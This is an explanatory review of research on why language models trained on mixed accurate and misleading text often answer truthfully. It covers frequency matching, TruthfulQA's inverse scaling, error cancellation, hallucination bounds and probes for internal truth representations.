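# Why language models answer truthfully despite being trained on a mix of accurate and misleading internet text

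## The puzzle: an objective that never mentions truth

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers make one by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until it predicts a huge body of text well, much of it from the internet. That text includes textbooks and encyclopaedias, but also rumours, conspiracy theories and mistakes. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: the US Centers for Disease Control writes that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, while the website InfoWars writes that DNA contaminants in the shots can cause cancer. Neither sentence is labelled as true or false.

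Even so, models often answer such questions correctly, and researchers can often tell from a model's internal activity whether the statement it is processing is true or false. The training procedure rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true, so it rewards neither correct answers nor an internal distinction between true and false statements.

### Predicting the next token

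Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text, called the context, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020), a good model given "The food was" puts high probability on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this across the whole body of text.

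The average of this penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

L = E[ −log p(w | s) ]

Here s is a context from the training text, w is the token that follows it, p(w | s) is the probability the model gave to that token, and E is the average over all the text. Truth does not appear in the formula. Saunshi and colleagues note that the loss is minimised only when, for every context, the model's probabilities equal the proportions in which the possible next tokens follow that context in the text.

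Suppose that 100 documents contain the same question, and that 70 answer A and 30 answer B. If a model assigns probability p to A, its average loss on the answer is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, so the ideal model answers A 70% of the time. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if the 70 documents repeat a myth, the ideal model repeats it 70% of the time.

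This behaviour is called frequency matching. The output also depends on how the software picks a token from the probabilities. If it samples, A appears in about seven answers out of ten. If it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, A appears every time, even though its share in the text is 70%.

Frequency matching is an idealisation, since no real model reaches the minimum loss, and simple word counts predict real answers badly. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories, with "oak", "Zeus" and "Sahara" among the favourites. The most popular answer was also the most common word in general text in only 14 categories. If the models had answered in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have had an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. However, the loss depends on how often people write "oak"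 when asked for a tree, not on how often the word appears in print overall. The census is therefore stronger evidence against matching overall word frequency than against matching conditional frequency.

### What the context gives away

The example above treats the 100 documents as if they were alike up to the answer, but real documents differ. Suppose 50 of them come from carefully edited publications, of which 48 answer A, and 50 come from a careless forum, of which 22 answer A, so the total is still 70. A model that ignores the difference can't get its average loss below 0.61, but one that detects it, perhaps from the spelling, can give A a probability of 96% in the publications and 44% on the forum, which lowers its average loss to 0.43.

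The puzzle can be solved because the model's predictions depend on context. Anything in the context that indicates whether the continuation will be true or false can help lower the loss, so training tends to make the model sensitive to it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) calculate the size of this reduction for an idealised corpus in which each document makes two claims, either both correct or both random. A model that infers the kind of document from the first claim lowers its loss on the second by up to one bit, and the reduction is greatest when the two kinds of document are equally common.

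In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) shows the effect in a small experiment based on an imaginary encyclopaedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. The network's own articles mostly kept to one point of view. Of these, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an O-type author. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type of unseen articles with 98% accuracy, although the training data did not include author types. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state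 for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

According to Andreas, the network as a whole has no coherent view of the toy world, since one article contradicts the next; only the authors it imitates have beliefs. Nothing in this world makes the A-type authors right and the B-type authors wrong, so learning to tell the groups apart did not teach the network to tell truth from falsehood. A model trained on real text can learn that distinction only if true passages share some feature that false passages lack. Explanations of truthful answers differ mainly over what that feature is.

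### Base models and later training

Developers train a model in stages. The first, pre-training, trains it to predict the next token in a huge body of text and produces a base model. A base model continues documents, so it may answer a question or follow it with five more, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example dialogues, ratings of its answers, and tasks with checkable results. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Researchers also fine-tune models for experiments, for instance on a few hundred true answers, to see what else changes.

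The puzzle is clearest for base models, because post-training can reward correct answers directly and accounts for part of the accuracy of today's assistants. The two stages also affect a model's probabilities differently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pre-training should produce calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match real frequencies, because if scaling a model's higher probabilities up or down together would reduce the loss, training has not reached a minimum. They point to measurements on OpenAI's GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and matched it less closely afterward.

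### Storing an answer, representing it as true, and giving it

"The model knows the answer" can mean several things. The model may have stored the answer in its parameters, so that some prompt would elicit it. It may represent the answer as true, so that its internal state differs between this answer and a false one. Or it may output the answer when a user asks. The statement can easily be true in one of these senses and false in another. For example, a model that can complete both the CDC's sentence and the InfoWars one has stored both the correct claim and the false one, but storage alone does not determine which it will output.

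In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and counted the fact as encoded if the model usually supplied the missing name or date. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it, two of which went from the answer back to the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them unless they could first write out intermediate reasoning. Many wrong answers therefore come from a failure to retrieve a fact rather than from its absence.

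To test what a model represents, researchers have to examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of those numbers. Researchers train the probe on statements they have already labelled true or false, then try it on new ones. If true and false statements separate along one direction in the space of activations, they call that a truth direction. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

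A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting probability rather than truth, because true statements are often more probable. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) therefore included negated statements about cities, for which truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. A probe that works on these statements must be detecting something other than the probability of the text.

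What a model represents can differ greatly from what it outputs. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked three models of up to about 9 billion parameters some 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then compared how well the model's own output probabilities and a probe on its activations ranked right answers above wrong ones. The probe did 40% better on average, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for the Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) also reports that a model's activations can identify the correct answer while the model generates a wrong one.

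Researchers dispute how much of this is hidden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the model answered YES to all of them. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO gave a score of 0.89, so the information was largely available without the probe. The model still always answered YES because its output scores were biased too strongly in that direction. Correcting this bias with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe added almost nothing to the output scores.

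Villuri and colleagues also found that when models write free-form answers, ten surface features of the text can predict correctness as well as a probe does. Their main task was logic, so this finding does not overturn the result on factual questions, where Gekhman and colleagues did compare the probe with output probabilities. But a good probe score is weak evidence of concealment until someone has checked whether simpler signals predict correctness equally well.

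### Copied falsehoods and invented ones

A model can be wrong because its training text is wrong, or because it has not learned the text well enough. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tests models on questions that invite popular misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high probability under the training text. When GPT-3 wrote that coughing can help stop a heart attack, it was plausibly repeating a common belief. Its answer of 14,812 for 1241 times 123 (the product is 152,643) came instead from a failure to learn multiplication. Fitting the training text more closely should correct the arithmetic but make the medical advice worse.

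Hallucinations are false answers that the model makes up without support from its training text. Kalai and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any plausible falsehood. They prove that a calibrated base model will produce some errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. In their standard example, birthdays, no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so the model can only memorise it, and a single mention gives it little to learn from. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

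Some researchers distinguish hallucination from factual error by what they check an answer against. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, compares answers with the model's training data or its prompt. Checking factuality requires an outside source of facts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same distinction. Under this definition, a myth copied faithfully from the training data is false but is not a hallucination. The puzzle of truthful answers mostly concerns copied falsehoods, where the training text contains both a correct answer and a wrong one. Joshi and colleagues set hallucinations aside for that reason.

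### What counts as true

Researchers in this field do not share a definition of truth, and the definition limits what an experiment can show.

Lin and colleagues count a claim as true if it is literally true of the real world, by standards like those of scientific articles or Wikipedia. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score perfectly on truthfulness; they measure informativeness separately. An outside checker disagreed with 7% of their reference answers. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with the facts that most experts in a domain agree on. Definitions like these fit what users care about, and they allow questions on which the popular answer is wrong. But nobody controls what the training text contains about such questions, so an experimenter who sees a correct answer cannot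 easily tell whether the model favoured truth or the text merely contained more true statements than false ones.

Marks and Tegmark use only simple, uncontroversial statements, such as statements about which country a city is in. This keeps a model's ignorance from affecting the results, but they acknowledge that it also means they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

Artificial training data give more control. In the synthetic corpus of Ravfogel and colleagues, a subject's true attribute is by construction the one that appears with it most often. Such an experiment can show how a network comes to separate true from false internally, but not whether it prefers truth over the majority, because the majority is always right in that corpus. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, defines truth as mathematical correctness and includes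 each problem in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution exactly half of the probability, so any excess needs another explanation. But correct answers in mathematics follow from rules, and the finding may not carry over to facts about vaccines or birthdays, which no short rule generates.

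### The explanations on offer

Researchers have proposed several answers to the puzzle, and more than one could be right.

- On most questions the correct answer is the one that people write most often, and the model memorises it.
- Writers who are right agree with one another while writers who are wrong err in different ways, so the correct answer gathers more probability than any single mistake.
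- Authors who tend to be right resemble one another, and a model learns to recognise and imitate them as a group, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona.
- Style, spelling, a named source or a verdict from a fact-checking site marks some text as reliable, and the model learns to use the mark.
- True statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones, so keeping track of truth helps to predict what comes next, as Ravfogel and colleagues propose.
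- Correct answers follow from consistent rules and many errors do not, which makes the correct answers easier to predict, an idea that Krestnikov set out to test.

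## 2021–2022: models repeat what much of the text says

The simplest explanation for truthful answers is that a model gives the answer people write most often, which is usually correct. The earliest evidence for this comes from questions where the most common answer is wrong.

### Questions that invite a myth

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that they thought some people would get wrong and tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. They discarded the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model. They also collected true and false reference answers for each question, and found many of the false ones by searching the internet for misconceptions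 about the topic. The true answers about where Walt Disney's body is, for instance, mention cremation and a cemetery in Glendale, California, while the false ones claim that it was frozen or buried under Disneyland.

The models answered in full sentences, with greedy decoding, after a short prompt of unrelated trivia. Lin and colleagues graded the answers themselves without seeing which model had written each one. They gave every answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed score, such as 0.9 for "mostly true" and 0.2 for a hedged falsehood. They counted answers scoring 0.5 or higher as true. For comparison, a person answered questions with internet access and about two minutes for each. Of this person's answers, 94% were true and 87% were both true and informative.

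GPT-3 gave true answers to 20% of the questions. When the prompt instead described a professor who avoids common myths and declines to comment unless completely certain, 58% of its answers were true, the best result of any model. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, so nearly all of the gain came from uninformative answers. A prompt that imitated a conspiracy theorist lowered the share of true answers to 12.5%.

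Lin and colleagues' result on model size drew the most attention. They tested several sizes of GPT-3 and of GPT-Neo/J, which has a similar design but was trained on different text.

| Model | Parameters | True answers | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37% | 14% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32% | 19% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20% | 18% |
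| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 44% | 10% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 1.3 billion | 38% | 16% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 2.7 billion | 40% | 22% |
| GPT-Neo/J | 6 billion | 27% | 18% |

Larger models usually do better on language tasks, but they did worse on TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues call this pattern inverse scaling and had expected it, because a model that fits its training text more closely also learns more of its myths. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest wrote that you will have seven years of bad luck.

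The share of answers that were both true and informative, shown in the last column of the table, did not fall as the models grew; if anything, it rose and then levelled off. The small models scored well on truth largely because many of their answers were uninformative, as with the mirror, and an answer without content can't repeat a myth. But this can't fully explain why the larger models scored lower on truth, because Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version in which uninformative answers weren't possible. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the true and false reference answers. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 12% lower than its 125-million-parameter relative, and most models scored below chance.

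### Is it imitation?

Lin and colleagues had selected more than half of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, so its wrong answers might have come from odd phrasing rather than from repeating what people believe. To check this, they changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary question of the same form. GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when the question was changed to mops, it answered cleaning floors. On these control questions, larger models were more truthful in every family, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-J did well. Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores. Truthfulness on the original questions also fell with size for GPT-J, although nobody had selected them for its failures.

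With the same prompt and training, the model answered a control question about mops truthfully but repeated folklore when asked about broomsticks. A model that gives the most common answer would behave this way.

The selection did have some effect. On the 380 questions that Lin and colleagues had not tried out beforehand, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.38 at the smallest size to 0.26 at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose slightly to 0.28 at 175 billion. So the last step of the decline in the table above, from 24% to 20%, may have occurred because the researchers picked questions that the largest model failed. GPT-Neo/J's score on the same 380 questions fell from 0.38 to 0.29, with no upturn. The evidence for imitation is also indirect, because Lin and colleagues inferred that the myths were common in the training text and did not count them.

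### The trend turns upward

Lin and colleagues report that three newer model families soon broke the pattern, with multiple-choice scores rising again at the largest sizes: Gopher, whose developers had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources; InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences; and a model from Anthropic that was trained further to answer as if it had been given a prompt encouraging honesty. The rise was slow enough that, if InstructGPT's trend continued in a straight line, its score would reach only 48% at 10²⁰ parameters, compared with 95% for a person. Lin and colleagues expected real progress to be faster.

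Changes in training, and not only size, contributed to this upturn. Without the extra training, Anthropic's model showed the same decline as GPT-3. Gopher was trained on better text, and InstructGPT was trained with human ratings. Each of these changes makes truthful answers more likely in a way that enlarging the network alone does not.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, argue that scores that fall as models grow can rise again at larger sizes. They cite earlier results showing this pattern on TruthfulQA, which they did not test themselves. Those results came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Their own experiments used eleven other tasks on which larger models had done worse. They ran these on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training computation of any model previously tested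 on the tasks. Scores fell and then rose with size on six tasks, still got worse on four, and simply improved on one.

Wei and colleagues proposed that each task contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models fall for the distractor, and large ones learn to ignore it. One of the tasks, Memo Trap, resembles TruthfulQA in this respect. It asks for a famous quotation with a changed ending, and the distractor is to recite the original. PaLM's accuracy fell from 55% with 1 billion parameters to 31% with 62 billion, then partly recovered to 40% with 540 billion. Adding one worked example with its reasoning written out raised the largest model's accuracy to 83%.

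Wei and colleagues describe the distractor explanation as speculative and did not test it. Scaling trends can also reverse for the worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that on one task, resisting instructions planted in the input, performance first improved with model size and then declined. For TruthfulQA, the distractor idea would require a large model to separate "what people say about mirrors" from "what happens when a mirror breaks", and to use the second when asked a plain question. This takes more than repeating the most frequent claim, and U-shaped curves alone can't show how a model would learn to do it.

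### What a TruthfulQA score can show

Post-training has since reduced the errors that TruthfulQA measures. Kalai and colleagues list common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the falsehoods that post-training makes rarer. A current assistant's high TruthfulQA score is therefore poor evidence about what pre-training does.

The test has other weaknesses. Its questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a newer model may have been trained on them and could score well by memorising the answers, without any general tendency to answer truthfully. Some of the answers are also open to dispute. After two outsiders checked samples of the questions, Lin and colleagues reworded 43 questions and estimated that readers would still disagree with their verdicts on 2–6%. Differences of a few points between models may therefore reflect the grading. They also warned that a good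 score would not show that a model is truthful in specialised fields, long articles or extended conversation.

The original experiment is still informative because it tested early models that had learned mostly by imitation. Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on part of the benchmark to test their proposal about truthful authors.

### Why imitation might not be enough

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) list imitating human text from the web among the techniques that may lead to untruthful systems, along with training a system to attract clicks. A model trained to imitate people well will also repeat their common errors. They note that asking GPT-3 to be accurate helps considerably, but that it still produces the superstition about mirrors.

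They also argue that training on human examples, or on human judgements of truth, works only while people can tell which statements are true. They compare a person judging a more knowledgeable system to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The remedies they suggest include training on curated and annotated text, looking facts up in trusted sources, and rewarding answers that people rate as true.

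Evans and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A system is truthful if its statements match the world, and honest if they match its own beliefs. A model that believed breaking a mirror brings bad luck would be honest but untruthful when it said so. Imitating its training text more closely would not correct the error, because the superstition is part of that text.

By this argument, imitation doesn't guarantee true answers. An imitator could still be right most of the time, and GPT-3's answers about mops show that it often is. How often depends on how common the correct answer is in the text compared with incorrect ones.

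### Memorising the common answer

Nearly every text that names the capital of France names Paris, so a model that matches the frequencies in its training text will name Paris too. It will be highly accurate on topics where people mostly write the truth and write it often enough for the model to learn it.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), Kang and Choi found that models tend to prefer words that often appear together, even over the correct answer. For example, a model might name Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two names so often occur together. How often words appear together is only a rough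 measure of how often the text makes a particular claim, so a model that relies on it can make errors that no writer made.

Repetition also affects how quickly a model learns. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied how often facts recurred in the biographies they used to fine-tune models. When fewer facts appeared only once, the models' recall plateaued for less time during training, and the models made up fewer facts afterward. Storage is now less of an obstacle for well-documented facts. The leading models of 2025 had encoded almost all of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested.

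A document count alone does not settle which answer wins when the documents disagree. A myth can appear in thousands of them.

### When a minority of correct texts is enough

A model can answer a question correctly even when most texts get it wrong, as long as the correct answer is more common than any single error. Suppose 40% of the texts that answer a question give the truth, and the other 60% are split evenly among six different errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the truth a probability of 0.4 and each error a probability of 0.1. Sampling from these probabilities produces a wrong answer 60% of the time, but greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, produces the right answer every time.

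If the same 60% of texts all share one misconception, the truth still has a probability of 0.4, but the misconception has 0.6, so greedy decoding never gives the truth. The two cases have the same number of mistaken texts and differ only in whether the mistakes agree.

Between sampling and greedy decoding lies a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and lower temperatures favour whichever answer is already ahead. In the example, the truth comes out this often:

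| Temperature | Six scattered errors | One shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

So greedy decoding gives the truth only if the truth is more common than any single error, even if errors outnumber it in total. This is more likely when people make mistakes independently than when they copy one another. People who misremember the year of a battle will give different years, but most people who believe that a broken mirror brings bad luck heard it from someone else.

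Language models choose tokens, not whole claims, so they may repeat a fixed saying over a more common claim that people word in different ways. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that there are many ways to word any fact. Suppose writers phrase the truth in four ways that begin differently, each with a probability of 10%, while a slogan with a probability of 15% always begins the same way. Greedy decoding then starts the slogan, even though the truth has a total probability of 40%.

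### Models that outperform their sources

If errors cancel out in this way, a model could be more accurate than anyone whose text it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess, and gave the networks no board or rules. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300 and a third from players rated up to 1500. The researchers then measured each network's rating in games against Stockfish, a chess program.

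At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1 this advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. A network that fits its data perfectly plays each move as often as the players did, so its expected result is the average of theirs, and an average can't exceed its highest value. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a vote. If weak players blunder in different ways, each blunder gets few votes and the sound move wins.

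The gain came mostly from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature to near zero raised that chance by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The network also picked Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players were too similar. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in the 1500 group than in the weaker groups. They think that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Stronger players share their remaining weaknesses, so a vote among them does not remove those weaknesses.

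In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the test to facts. They took a network of facts with the structure of Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the real names with invented ones so that no model could have learned the facts earlier. They then created simulated experts. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a wrong belief about each of the rest, such as the wrong country or person. The researchers chose these errors at random, separately for each expert. They then generated 10 million paragraphs from the experts' beliefs and trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on them.

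With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. Having more experts helped because their errors were spread more evenly. With only a few, two experts who make the same error can outnumber the one who is right.

All this depends on people making mistakes independently, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions. They suggest that the truth could still prevail because people may write more about what they know well. If lawyers write most of the text about law, the correct answer can dominate that text even though most people would get it wrong. In a second experiment, each expert was reliable in certain areas and tended to leave out facts from other areas. With enough experts, the model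 came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

The second experiment is weaker support than it looks. Abreu and colleagues still drew each expert's wrong beliefs at random, so the text contained many scattered errors but no popular misconception. The remedy also works by changing the proportions of the text, so a model that follows the most common answer still depends on those proportions as much as before.

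TruthfulQA tested models on real shared errors. The models used greedy decoding, which filters out scattered mistakes best, and still repeated the myths. When Lin and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 instead, larger models were again less truthful. Frequency and agreement together explain why a model can be right when most of its sources are wrong, and why it fails on questions about broomsticks and mirrors. They don't explain why it would prefer a true answer that is no more common than a single competing false answer. Krestnikov later created this situation on purpose, with correct and false answers in equal numbers.

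### Facts that appear only once

Many facts appear in only one document, such as a birthday in an obituary or a decision in the minutes of a local meeting, so a model can't learn them from agreement between documents. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must make up such facts at a certain rate, and the 2025 result on birthdays builds on their proof.

The proof starts from a method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, that estimates how much of a source a random sample has missed from the share of draws that appear in the sample exactly once. For example, if you draw statements at random from a large source and half of your draws are statements you have seen only once, about half of what you draw next will be new to you.

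A model with calibrated probabilities has to reserve about that much probability for statements outside its training text. But it can't tell which of those unseen statements are true. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post about someone who had a tuna sandwich at a certain place last Tuesday. For every true sentence of this form there are vastly more false ones that sound just as plausible, so nearly all of the reserved probability falls on falsehoods. In their simplest version, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training texts:

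hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of documents, M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, F is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, and H is the number of plausible false ones. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from real frequencies. With a large training text and far more possible falsehoods than facts, the last two terms are tiny. If half the posts about lunches describe a lunch that appears nowhere else in the training text, about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes will be fictional.

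The result covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. It gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic or on facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala include book and article titles among these frequent facts, since authors and indexes repeat them widely. Models still often invented references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

They also assume that each document states at most one fact, that nobody prompts the model, and that every unseen statement is on average equally likely to be true. The bound depends heavily on the last assumption. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version of the bound without a related assumption, about the probabilities of unseen facts, no longer rules anything out once the training text is large enough.

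### The 2025 extension

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". It compares producing a correct statement with judging whether a given statement is correct. We can use any model as a judge by counting a statement as correct when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose we test the model this way on a mixture of half correct statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus a term for miscalibration and a term that shrinks as the ratio of possible errors to correct answers grows. Where no pattern separates correct statements from incorrect ones, as with strangers' birthdays, the model cannot pass the test, so it must also make mistakes when it writes.

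For arbitrary facts this leads to a formula. Let N be the number of training examples, each a question with its answer. Let s be the singleton rate, the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once in training, divided by N. Let E be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ the miscalibration. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

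For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. With only 1 million examples, the third term grows to 0.12 and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to about 8%, so the bound is useful only for large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than roughly the singleton rate, so for large N the bound can't be raised much.

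Hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text, because people rarely write that way. The bound applies to base models that fit their training text well, and a post-trained model can fall outside it by giving up some calibration.

The theorem also doesn't cover copied falsehoods, because it assumes the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues discuss popular myths only briefly, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and expect errors in the text to raise the real error rate.

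Miao and Kearns tested the relationship directly with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and changed how often records repeated to vary the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The slope was half that expected of a perfectly calibrated model, which is consistent with the theory because miscalibration also rose.

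They then worsened the calibration on purpose. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without a loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups they tried. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, and this result suggests that doing so can increase hallucination. The result also fits the frequency explanation, because repetition shifts probability toward statements the model has seen, and all of those were true in this experiment.

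### Correct answers that nobody wrote

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, question the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which would mean that a model could almost never state a new truth. The assumption may be right for statements about lunches, but it is wrong for chemistry, where known compounds make some unknown ones more plausible than others. They therefore divide unseen statements into arbitrary ones and a smaller "frontier" of promising candidates. If each frontier candidate the model proposes has probability g of being true, the model makes g/(1 − g) discoveries for each frontier falsehood. This is one discovery per falsehood when g is 1/2, and one for every nine falsehoods when g is 1/10.

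Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, then checked the proposals against results published after the training data ended. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct discoveries, although a large share of such facts also makes models invent people's birthdays.

Abreu and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. They asked a 1-billion-parameter model questions that required two facts, each known to a different simulated expert, so no single expert could have answered. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules based on which names occur together. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. The training text contained none of these answers, so the model could not have picked the most common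 one and had to use how the facts in the text fit together.

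## 2022–2023: evidence that models represent truth internally

In 2022 and 2023, several research groups found evidence that a language model's true answers have something in common inside the network. A classifier that had learned to separate true from false statements about some topics, using only the model's activations, could often do the same for a topic it had never seen. If a model only reproduced the most common answer to each question, its true answers would not need to share anything internally. How often each claim appears in the training text can't explain the result, unless the classifier was only detecting how familiar a statement is, a possibility researchers have debated ever since. Besides asking which answer is most common, researchers began to ask how a model that only learns to predict text comes to separate true statements from false ones.

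The models in these experiments were those of the time. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and all were much weaker than today's.

### Asking a model about its own answers

The simplest test of whether a model represents truth is to ask it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. A model first answered a question in its own words. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer and measured the probability it gave to "True" when choosing between "True" and "False". The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, programming and supplying the last word of a passage. When the largest model gave "True" a probability above 0.5, its answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. The difference grew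 with model size.

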